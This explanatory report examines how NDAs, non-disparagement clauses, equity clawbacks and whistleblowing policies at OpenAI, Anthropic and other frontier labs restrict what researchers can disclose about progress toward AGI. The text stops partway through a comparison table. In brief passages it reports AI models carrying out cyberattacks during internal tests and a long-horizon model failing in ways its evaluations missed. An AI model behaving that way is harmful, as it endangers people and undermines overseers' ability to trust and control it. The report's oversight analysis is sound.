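# How confidentiality agreements at frontier AI labs limit what researchers can disclose about progress toward AGI

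## What do lab researchers know before the public does, and which agreements bind them?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Several of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Their staff sign contracts that restrict what they may tell outsiders, during the job and after it. Most technology companies use similar contracts, but they matter more at frontier labs because the first evidence that a lab is getting close to AGI will probably appear inside the company. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. Such people are insiders, meaning current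 or former employees or contractors with non-public knowledge of a lab's systems.

### What insiders see first

Labs have stronger models than the ones they have released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make the unreleased models safe enough to release. In one publicly known case, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

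Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the top of its line. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating training data and agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself. The company had no plans to release it. Asked why, Anthropic told reporters that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Research often produces models that are never released, so the existence of one does not show that anyone is hiding a breakthrough.

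Outsiders mostly lack detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that labs should publish or share about internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Insiders can see these facts, but other people usually can't. Evaluation scores are the easiest of them to pass on because a score fits in a sentence. The list includes scores on tests such as RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which covers software engineering.

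Training methods and the results of scaling up are harder to convey and commercially more sensitive. A lab finds out how much a new method or more computing power improves a model by training one and testing it. Someone who has seen several such results can make a decent guess at how strong the next model will be before it exists. Charnock and colleagues warn that even details of which earlier models a model was built from, or how computing power was divided, could reveal business plans, because a competitor might learn of a new training run well before release.

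Insiders also know whether their company runs its own models for minutes or for days without human steering, and what share of the changes to the training process human experts review. If a lab shifted computing power and staff toward internal use of its models, that would suggest it is automating its own research. Outsiders would see little of that shift in the lab's products.

Lab researchers also learn of incidents before the public does. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways its tests had missed, and that it had paused access. The same model had done the mathematical work that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture (Tarre, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, 2026), so the staff who used it saw a capability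 advance and a safety failure in one system. Anthropic's August report included a longer-running case, in which the company ran contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

Labs' disclosures after an incident can also be incomplete. After Anthropic reported cyberattacks that its models had carried out during internal tests, Rep. Casar sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered, including whether the three known incidents were the only ones (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California already requires developers to give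 regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries are private, so Nolan's conclusion about the public mostly holds.

Access to information within a lab depends on an employee's job. Anthropic withheld some text from the public version of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it considered the text commercially sensitive, but let its technical employees read it. A recruiter at Anthropic may know little more than the public.

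### Capability jumps, and why "close to AGI" is an awkward thing to disclose

A capability jump is an advance in what a model can do that is clearly larger than the recent trend predicts, so a record score alone doesn't qualify. Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model, and called it a "step change", only after an accidental data leak in March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company used that leap as a yardstick in its August risk report, writing that Model 2 showed no capability jump of the size seen between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

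However, even insiders may have trouble telling a jump in capability from ordinary progress. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture increases in capability. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, a much better model gets nearly the same score.

"We are close to AGI" is even further from a measurement, because people mean different things by the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels in 2023, in which a system counts as "competent AGI" if it matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, with higher levels above that. AI leaders have also long forecast systems that far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. This is a much higher bar,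 and Mills reports that the labs' internal models have not reached it. No agreed test settles which standard to use, so two researchers could agree on the scores and everything else that happened in the lab, yet disagree about whether AGI is years away or already here.

The word "close" then adds a forecast, which assumes that the trend will hold and that more training will supply whatever abilities are missing. Even a lab's formal statements about the present depend on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based this mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, as the outside evaluator METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic also monitors whether AI progress has reached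 twice its pace before AI began to speed it up. In August it judged that this had not happened but was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The scores and training results behind a lab researcher's AGI forecast are plainly confidential. The forecast itself may not be, since an outsider could arrive at the same date from public data, but it is less clear how a court would treat a forecast that rests on secret evidence. The public can't tell how much of the forecast rests on inside information. A researcher who keeps to the contract can therefore share a forecast, but not the evidence that would make it more credible than an outsider's.

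### What each agreement forbids

Five kinds of contract terms affect what an insider may say. Several often appear in the same paperwork, which is probably why news coverage tends to call them all "NDAs".

| Term | What the signer gives up | Usual time of signing | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement (NDA) | Sharing the company's non-public information | On joining | During the job and after departure, often until the information becomes public |
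| Non-disparagement clause | Criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts | On leaving, often in return for severance pay | As the text provides; for life in OpenAI's former exit agreements |
| General release | Legal claims against the company, usually over past events | On leaving | Permanently, for the claims it covers |
| Arbitration clause | Taking a dispute to open court | Usually on joining | Normally beyond the end of the job |
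| Clause concealing the agreement | Mentioning the agreement's terms, or that it exists | Together with the agreement it conceals | Usually as long as that agreement |

The confidentiality agreement is the main restriction on what researchers can disclose about progress toward AGI. It covers scores, methods, internal uses and unreported incidents, and it applies whether a researcher wants to boast about an unreleased model or raise an alarm about it. Trade-secret law, which protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, would cover much of the same material even if nobody had signed anything.

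A non-disparagement clause restricts the opinions a researcher can express, even when those opinions reveal no confidential information. For example, a former researcher who reads a lab's published incident report and calls the company reckless breaches this clause but not the confidentiality agreement. If the company cancelled the clause, the researcher could call it reckless but still couldn't disclose the next model's scores.

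Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign its exit agreement in 2024, so he never promised not to criticise the company. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, quotes him as saying afterwards that he was "still not completely free to speak", because he had accepted confidentiality obligations on joining. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements that year, which freed former staff to criticise the companies but not to describe unreleased models.

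In a general release, a departing employee gives up the right to sue, typically in exchange for severance or some other benefit. The release doesn't restrict speech by itself, but an employee who believes the company pushed them out for raising a safety concern may lose the chance to prove it in court. The release is also a convenient place to add other promises, including promises of silence.

Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. Unlike court filings, arbitration papers generally aren't open to the public, so the public may never see an insider's evidence about how a lab behaved. AIWI calls forced arbitration a common tool for keeping corporate misconduct private.

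The oddest of the five clauses conceals the agreement's existence, so outsiders cannot tell whether a silent former employee is content or has promised to keep quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements contained such a clause. AIWI quotes a commentator who explains that nobody had heard of these agreements because, until Kokotajlo refused, everyone had signed and then could not talk about them.

A confidentiality term can deter people even if it is legally weak. Bullock and Arnold think courts might refuse to enforce a broad NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but a researcher would have to risk a lawsuit before finding out.

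### Why equity that staff cannot freely sell gives the company leverage

Suing a former researcher is slow and attracts attention. A lab that pays its staff partly in its own shares can use those shares to pressure them more quietly after they leave.

Employees earn equity in instalments, commonly over about four years, through a process called vesting. Someone who leaves halfway through a four-year grant with even instalments keeps the vested half and loses the rest. The prospect of losing unvested equity is an ordinary incentive to stay and remain on good terms. Vested equity should be safe, because the employee has already earned it. In an equity clawback, the company cancels vested equity or forces the employee to return it. OpenAI's exit agreements put vested equity at risk for departing employees who refused to sign.

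Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, because no stock exchange trades them and the company can usually restrict private transfers. Most of the cash comes from tender offers, which are sales the company organises for current and former staff. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cites an estimate that OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, bringing its employees more than $9 billion. In August OpenAI completed another, of about $7 billion, buying the shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026).

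In a sale of this kind, the company has a large say over the timing, the price and who may take part. A former employee left off the list keeps their shares but has no date on which they can sell them. Wilson adds that employees may owe tax on stock before they can sell any of it, so waiting can also cost them cash. 金融界 notes that staff also sell through separate private deals, but company-run sales are the main route. A lab can put pressure on a person without threatening them if they have most of their savings in the shares and know that the company controls the next sale.

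Once a company is listed on the stock market, former staff depend much less on management's goodwill to sell their shares, because the market supplies the buyers and the prospectus sets the schedule. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its non-founder directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The remaining shares come out of lock-up, a temporary ban on selling, in steps over about a year. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent, Alphabet, which have traded publicly for years. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put off a listing to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). The listing is now expected in the first half of that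 year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then, OpenAI's former researchers still rely largely on sales that the company runs.

Owning shares can also keep people quiet, even without pressure from the company. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected the listing to make many of the company's employees millionaires, if not billionaires. Employees who hold shares lose money if they give a public warning that lowers the share price. They would have this reason to stay quiet even without confidentiality agreements, so it is risky to infer from an insider's silence that a contract caused it.

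## How did OpenAI tie vested equity to silence in its exit agreements?

OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-documented case of a frontier lab using equity to keep former staff quiet, because some of those staff gave the paperwork to a journalist. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by the news site Vox on 17 May, revealed that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Vox published the documents with a second article on 22 May. The threat was spread across several documents that employees saw at different times, so it would have been hard for them to see the whole arrangement before resigning.

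### The company agreement behind the equity

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit-sharing units in a holding company called Aestas Management Company. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set an ordinary vesting schedule for these units. A quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

Under an unusual term, people who left OpenAI had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company and its other members. If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel all their units, including vested ones, effective the day they left. They would also have to return any payments on the units that, because of the cancellation, they should not have received.

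This passage concerns only legal claims, not criticism or secrecy. However, the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left the drafting to OpenAI. The agreement ruled out a few demands, such as making people give up claims over future events, but it did not stop OpenAI from adding new promises to the release. An employee who read the agreement when accepting the units could reasonably have expected to give up only the right to sue.

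OpenAI could also cut a former employee's units to zero after removing them as a member on certain grounds. Vox described this as a power over anyone the company fired, which is broader than the text. If someone lost their job without cause, OpenAI could end their membership but not cancel their vested units. One ground for cancellation was very broad, though, because OpenAI only had to determine in good faith that the person's continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests. A prominent former researcher who called the company reckless might well have met that standard.

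The company could also buy out a former employee's units at fair market value whenever it liked, and the person would then miss any later rise in price.

Nobody could transfer units without the company's consent. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to lead research at METR, recalled in a comment on the 2024 LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI had refused to let Barnes donate the equity or give it to another employee. That left tender offers as the way to sell, and the manager of Aestas, an OpenAI company for which Sam Altman signed, decided when each sale took place, at what price, and who could take part.

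### What a departing employee had to sign

An employee who resigned in 2024 received a letter from Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, its general counsel. In the version that Vox published, OpenAI (2024) declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company from their last day. Anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days of that date "in order to retain such Units".

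Signers of the release gave up the right to sue over past events, including claims about whistleblowing. They also promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI or its officers, directors, equity holders and affiliates in a way calculated to harm the company's reputation. This promise had no end date, so Piper described it as lasting for the rest of a person's life.

Signers also restated a very broad duty of confidentiality. They needed the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose protected information, which included forecasts, staffing, policies and "philosophies". A colleague's internal forecast of when AGI would arrive would probably have been covered.

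Another paragraph of the agreement required signers to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Signers were liable if any of those people disclosed the terms. Read literally, the wording covers only the agreement's terms and the settlement amount, but Piper took it to forbid people even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, and at least one signer understood it the same way.

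Someone who signed could still lose the equity. If OpenAI later established a breach, it could recover the units, along with damages and its legal costs, and the dispute would normally go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco. Keeping the equity therefore depended on staying quiet, and a critical remark could cost the signer more as the units rose in value.

OpenAI offered employees who signed this release only the right to keep units that had already vested, instead of the usual severance pay. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

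The lack of any new payment also creates a legal problem. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and it is debatable whether letting people keep what they have already earned counts. OpenAI could have argued that the units had always been subject to the 60-day condition, so agreeing not to cancel them was worth something. That argument is stronger for a plain release of claims than for a lifelong ban on criticism, which the Aestas agreement's release provision never mentioned. Barnes reported legal advice that the whole release was unlikely to be enforceable.

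Few people had time to get such advice before signing. The release became void if the employee did not sign within seven days, although the Aestas agreement allowed 60. OpenAI could have sent a new copy after the deadline, so the short deadline was its choice. When one former employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that they had to sign the release within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

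Most people gave in and signed, according to Vox. When one departing employee declined and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped mentioning cancellation and instead wrote that, without a signature, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". This threat relied on the manager's power to choose who could sell equity, and it let OpenAI truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

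Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not explain why someone at OpenAI had written the opposite, and Vox could not find out who had authorised it.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose

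Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at OpenAI, refused to sign the exit agreement. According to AIWI, he disclosed in May 2024 that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets then estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. Those figures imply a total net worth of about $2 million to $2.35 million, so losing the equity would have left the family with about $300,000 to $350,000.

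He did not know whether OpenAI would carry out the threat. The expected loss is the value of the equity multiplied by the chance of losing it. The table below shows the expected loss for several assumed chances, based on the $1.7 million figure and before tax.

| Assumed chance of cancellation | Expected loss | Certain loss that would feel as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17,000 | $38,000 |
| 5% | $85,000 | $181,000 |
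| 10% | $170,000 | $346,000 |
| 25% | $425,000 | $755,000 |
| 50% | $850,000 | $1,225,000 |
| 100% | $1,700,000 | $1,700,000 |

The expected loss understates the pressure, because most people dislike gambling with most of what they own. The right-hand column accounts for this with logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics that losing half your wealth hurts equally whether you start rich or poor. The formula is $2 million × (1 − 0.15^p), where p is the chance of cancellation and 0.15 is the share of wealth left afterward. A family with these preferences would pay about $346,000 to avoid a 10% chance of cancellation, about twice the expected loss. The threat could therefore work even on someone who thought OpenAI would probably never carry it out.

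It's hard to say how likely cancellation looked at the time. OpenAI later told Vox that it had never taken vested equity away, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". This suggests that Kokotajlo was not the only person to refuse, although some commentators thought he was. But hardly anyone discussed the agreements in public, so an employee facing the seven-day deadline would have struggled to find out how earlier refusals had ended.

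Kokotajlo said afterwards, "I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". He added that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. He was risking most of his family's wealth to keep that ability, which was limited because his confidentiality obligations from joining still applied.

OpenAI did not cancel Kokotajlo's equity in the end, but he had to decide whether to sign the exit agreement without knowing he would keep it. According to AIWI, Piper later recounted that the company contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Vox's first article.

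### The apology, the signatures and the release memo

On 18 May, the day after the first article, Altman posted an apology. In the post, which Vox reproduced, he acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling vested equity, and promised that OpenAI would not claw it back from people who refused to sign. He wrote of the practice, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

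The documents published on 22 May made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, which included the 60-day rule, as chief executive. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the resignation letter.

The two signatures are not equally strong evidence that the men knew about the clauses. The letter is short, and its sentence about vested units is hard to miss. The rule Altman signed is about 50 pages into a dense legal agreement, which a chief executive might sign without reading closely. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge and did not get a direct answer.

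In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov made a stronger accusation in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He alleged that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" (Fortune, 2025). This is one person's account, and Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor. But he claimed to know what Altman told staff, which the signatures cannot show.

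OpenAI announced on the day the documents came out that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones. It told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement.

People received different emails. One commenter under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quoted an outright release from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, while another quoted only a notice that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Barnes doubted that an informal email was legally binding, because the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. Neither wording cancelled the separate confidentiality agreement that staff had signed on joining.

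OpenAI also made an exception where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It did not name the people covered. Piper wrote under the same post that they included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had released, guessed at much the same group. If they were right, the exception covered few people, but these included some whose criticism would have carried the most weight.

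### How the secrecy hid the number of signers

Outsiders could not find out who had signed by asking, because answering honestly risked breaching the agreement. Current employees had the same problem, since the former colleagues who could have warned them about the exit papers had already signed.

In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Adam Scholl and co-authors compiled a list of former staff and concluded that over 500 people may have signed a non-disparagement agreement. This figure counts the former employees they could find, so it includes some people who never received the agreement and misses others who signed it. They also had to remove several names from their list of people in policy and safety-testing jobs who might be under the agreement. Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK AI Safety Institute, and Chris Painter, METR's head of policy, were among those who reported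 that they had never signed.

The title refers to warrant canaries, which are statements on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for data. If the statement disappears, readers can guess that a demand has arrived. Scholl and co-authors asked former OpenAI staff who were free of the agreement to say so publicly. Each announcement would make the silence of the others slightly stronger evidence that they were still bound.

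Few people responded. By early June 2024, five had publicly confirmed their release, about 1% of the estimated total. Seven, including Kokotajlo, had reported that the terms did not apply to them. Scholl and co-authors suspected that OpenAI had not written to everyone.

Piper disagreed and had better evidence. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to Piper before the memo all said afterwards that OpenAI had released them, as did many others. Apart from people with mutual clauses, Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. Those who had signed earlier did not reliably receive one but could get a release by writing to HR. These people had chosen to contact a journalist, so they may not be typical, but the count of public confirmations is probably a poor guide to how many people OpenAI released.

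The agreement's secrecy explains part of the gap. One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce the release but noticed that the email had lifted only the bans on criticism and on soliciting staff. The promise to keep the agreement secret still applied, so even saying "OpenAI released me" seemed to be a breach. This person asked OpenAI for permission and received it, but suspected that others had stayed quiet. Hilton also suggested that most people don't want to attach their name to a controversy or criticise a former employer.

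Not every signer felt threatened. Barnes had sold the equity in 2023 and could not recall thinking that OpenAI might take it back or block a sale. Barnes had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and thought that signing had mattered mainly because Barnes wanted to be known for keeping agreements. Hilton argued that enforcing the clause would have looked terrible for OpenAI, so its effect depended on how constrained each person felt. Outsiders can't measure that, and some signers may not have noticed the clause.

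### The complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, a month after current and former lab staff published the Right to Warn letter, it emerged that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. In a letter sent on their behalf on 1 July, they asked the agency's chair to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage reports to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley's office received a copy from whistleblowers and shared it, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblower Network News reported that the whistleblowers' lawyers argued OpenAI may have broken several laws, including SEC Rule 21F-17, which protects people who report to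 the agency.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm acting for the whistleblowers, lists four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
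- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to waive the financial rewards that Congress created to encourage whistleblowing.

The exit release that Vox published supports these allegations only in part. OpenAI included a sentence allowing signers to give information to any state or federal agency, and repeated the point in the arbitration paragraph. But the paragraph on confidential information required the chief operating officer's written consent for disclosures, with no exception for regulators. A lawyer reading the whole document would probably have concluded that reports to the SEC were allowed, but a worried employee who went straight to the confidentiality paragraph could easily have concluded that they were prohibited.

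The wording on rewards is also arguable. In one paragraph, signers gave up only money from OpenAI, but SEC rewards come from the government. In another, they gave up any money, not just money from OpenAI, if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. The complaint is confidential and may be based on other versions of the agreements, so we can't tell from the published release whether the allegations were right.

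The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one. They also wanted the agency to make OpenAI notify current and former employees of their right to report violations, and correct what they called a culture of secrecy. Because the demands covered past agreements as well, a promise to drop the clauses would not have met them.

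Five US senators wrote to Altman in July, asking him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. Grassley (2024) sent three further questions on 1 August and asked for answers by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, and requested copies of the new agreements. He asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and how they had ended. He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities over the same period, and whether it had agreed. Any such request would have suggested that some staff believed they needed permission to talk to the government.

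Nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any direct action, according to AIWI, whose account runs into 2026 and records no reply to Grassley. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the agreements and closed the case without the public finding out.

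## What do the labs' agreements and policies say now?

Since the 2024 dispute, OpenAI and Anthropic have given up most of their contractual power to stop former staff from criticising them. Both now publish rules on how staff may report concerns. Both still require confidentiality, and staff can disclose secret information about a dangerous model much more safely to a government agency than to the public. Employment contracts are mostly private, so the evidence comes from the labs' published policies and from their answers to outside surveys, which are harder to check.

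### OpenAI allows reports to government but treats leaks as misconduct

OpenAI was the first frontier lab to publish a whistleblowing policy, a three-page document released in October 2024. Its 13-page replacement, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

OpenAI's policy defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith worry that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society". Its examples include "emerging risk from new model capabilities" and breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks from its models. A researcher who thinks a jump in capability is dangerous can therefore report it. The definition fits less well if the researcher thinks the model is safe but believes the public should know how close OpenAI is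 to AGI.

OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches. Staff can also go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports and lets the company reply without learning who sent them.

OpenAI handles reports of AI safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment. Investigators in a misconduct case gather documents and interview people to decide whether somebody broke a rule. When the report is about AI safety, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. The approach has some justification, because a compliance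 officer can't settle a technical disagreement about risk. But it offers little to a researcher who believes that senior leaders understood the danger and went ahead anyway.

OpenAI's rules are less strict about reporting to the government. Staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first. OpenAI names the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline as examples. This wording rules out the consent requirement alleged in the 2024 complaint to the SEC.

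OpenAI's policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, so the company asks staff to report dangerous models and also to report colleagues who tell the press about them without permission. The policy's only passage on protected public disclosure is in an appendix for EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees, and researchers in San Francisco have no equivalent. In those EU countries, the law may protect people who go public if internal or official reports led to no proper action, if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if they have good reason to expect retaliation or destroyed evidence should they go to the authorities.

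OpenAI's promises may not bind the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. AIWI found no binding language on retaliation beyond what the law already requires. A researcher who lost their job after reporting a concern would therefore probably have to rely on whistleblower statutes. The policy still has some value, since breaking a published promise would embarrass OpenAI and could put off recruits.

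Former employees get even less. The policy's definition of OpenAI personnel leaves them out, except where EU law requires otherwise.

### Anthropic protects criticism more clearly than disclosure

Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. It has since added a narrower promise to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from "publicly raising safety concerns about Anthropic". Anyone who signs an Anthropic agreement with a non-disparagement clause can still raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists.

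The second part of Anthropic's promise addresses one of the worst features of OpenAI's old exit agreements, which stopped signers from explaining their silence. But Anthropic could still ask someone not to criticise its pay or products, for example. The promise also doesn't mention confidentiality.

Anthropic's risk reports illustrate how confidentiality can limit a critic. The company publishes a redacted version, gives a minimally redacted one to all staff with ordinary clearance, and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. If one of those 200 left and thought the public version hid a serious danger, they could call it misleading without breaking a non-disparagement term. But they would probably breach their duty of confidentiality if they quoted the missing passage, because protecting trade secrets is one of Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting text.

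In December 2025 Anthropic published its policy for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, becoming the second frontier lab to publish whistleblowing rules. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor how well the system works, which no other frontier lab had made publicly, but stressed that the document is incomplete because Anthropic covers other misconduct and breaches of law in internal policies that outsiders can't read. Anthropic updated the policy in February 2026 to let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

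Anthropic might breach its Responsible Scaling Policy by hiding a capability jump, though the jump would not in itself be a breach. The company has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks significantly greater than those of any model it has already analysed publicly. The promise covers risks from a badly misaligned model and from automated AI research. If Anthropic made that determination and published nothing for two months, an employee who knew would have a clear breach to report. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so a slow or lenient assessment would delay the deadline.

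Reports of a breach go to the executive responsible for Anthropic's policy or to another executive, and the board receives quarterly updates. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. Anthropic can rewrite the whole policy with the board's approval, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

The labs have been more cautious about legal protections, which they can't rewrite themselves. The Information reported that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had lobbied against whistleblower protection laws, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic endorsed the California law that now protects some AI whistleblowers.

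### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have revealed

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but Google's code of conduct, which applies to DeepMind's staff, describes how to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. In a late 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked about confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses that could deter safety disclosures. Google answered that it has clauses limiting public disclosure, but that staff may report freely inside the company or to regulators. It did not specify which kind it meant.

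Google also chose the survey's broadest answer on protection for outside disclosures. The question gave regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples. Both answers could be true if Google's clauses make an exception for cases where internal reporting fails, but outsiders can't check this without seeing their text. Google reported no changes in 2026.

Meta shares its whistleblower policy with staff but publishes only a summary, in its code of conduct. The company says it is developing a way to report breaches of its AI safety framework and specific catastrophic dangers. Those reports would go to several recipients, including Meta's chief AI officer, who might have made the decision an employee wanted to challenge.

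Meta is also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, signed one when she left and later wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, James Ball describes a public appearance in London where she mimed sealed lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. The case isn't about AI research, but anyone at Meta who has signed similar terms has reason to take them seriously.

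Less is known about xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, than about the other labs. xAI has no public policy and did not answer the institute's 2026 survey. In the earlier survey, it reported that its policy explicitly covered only breaches of law and protected outside disclosure only to a competent regulator. The policy also had no deadlines for handling reports. It might not apply to an employee worried about a legal but dangerous jump in capability.

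| Lab | Whistleblowing policy | Non-disparagement terms | Disclosure to the public | Employee shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public | Only in some mutual agreements | Leaks count as misconduct; limited protection in the EU | Private; company runs most sales |
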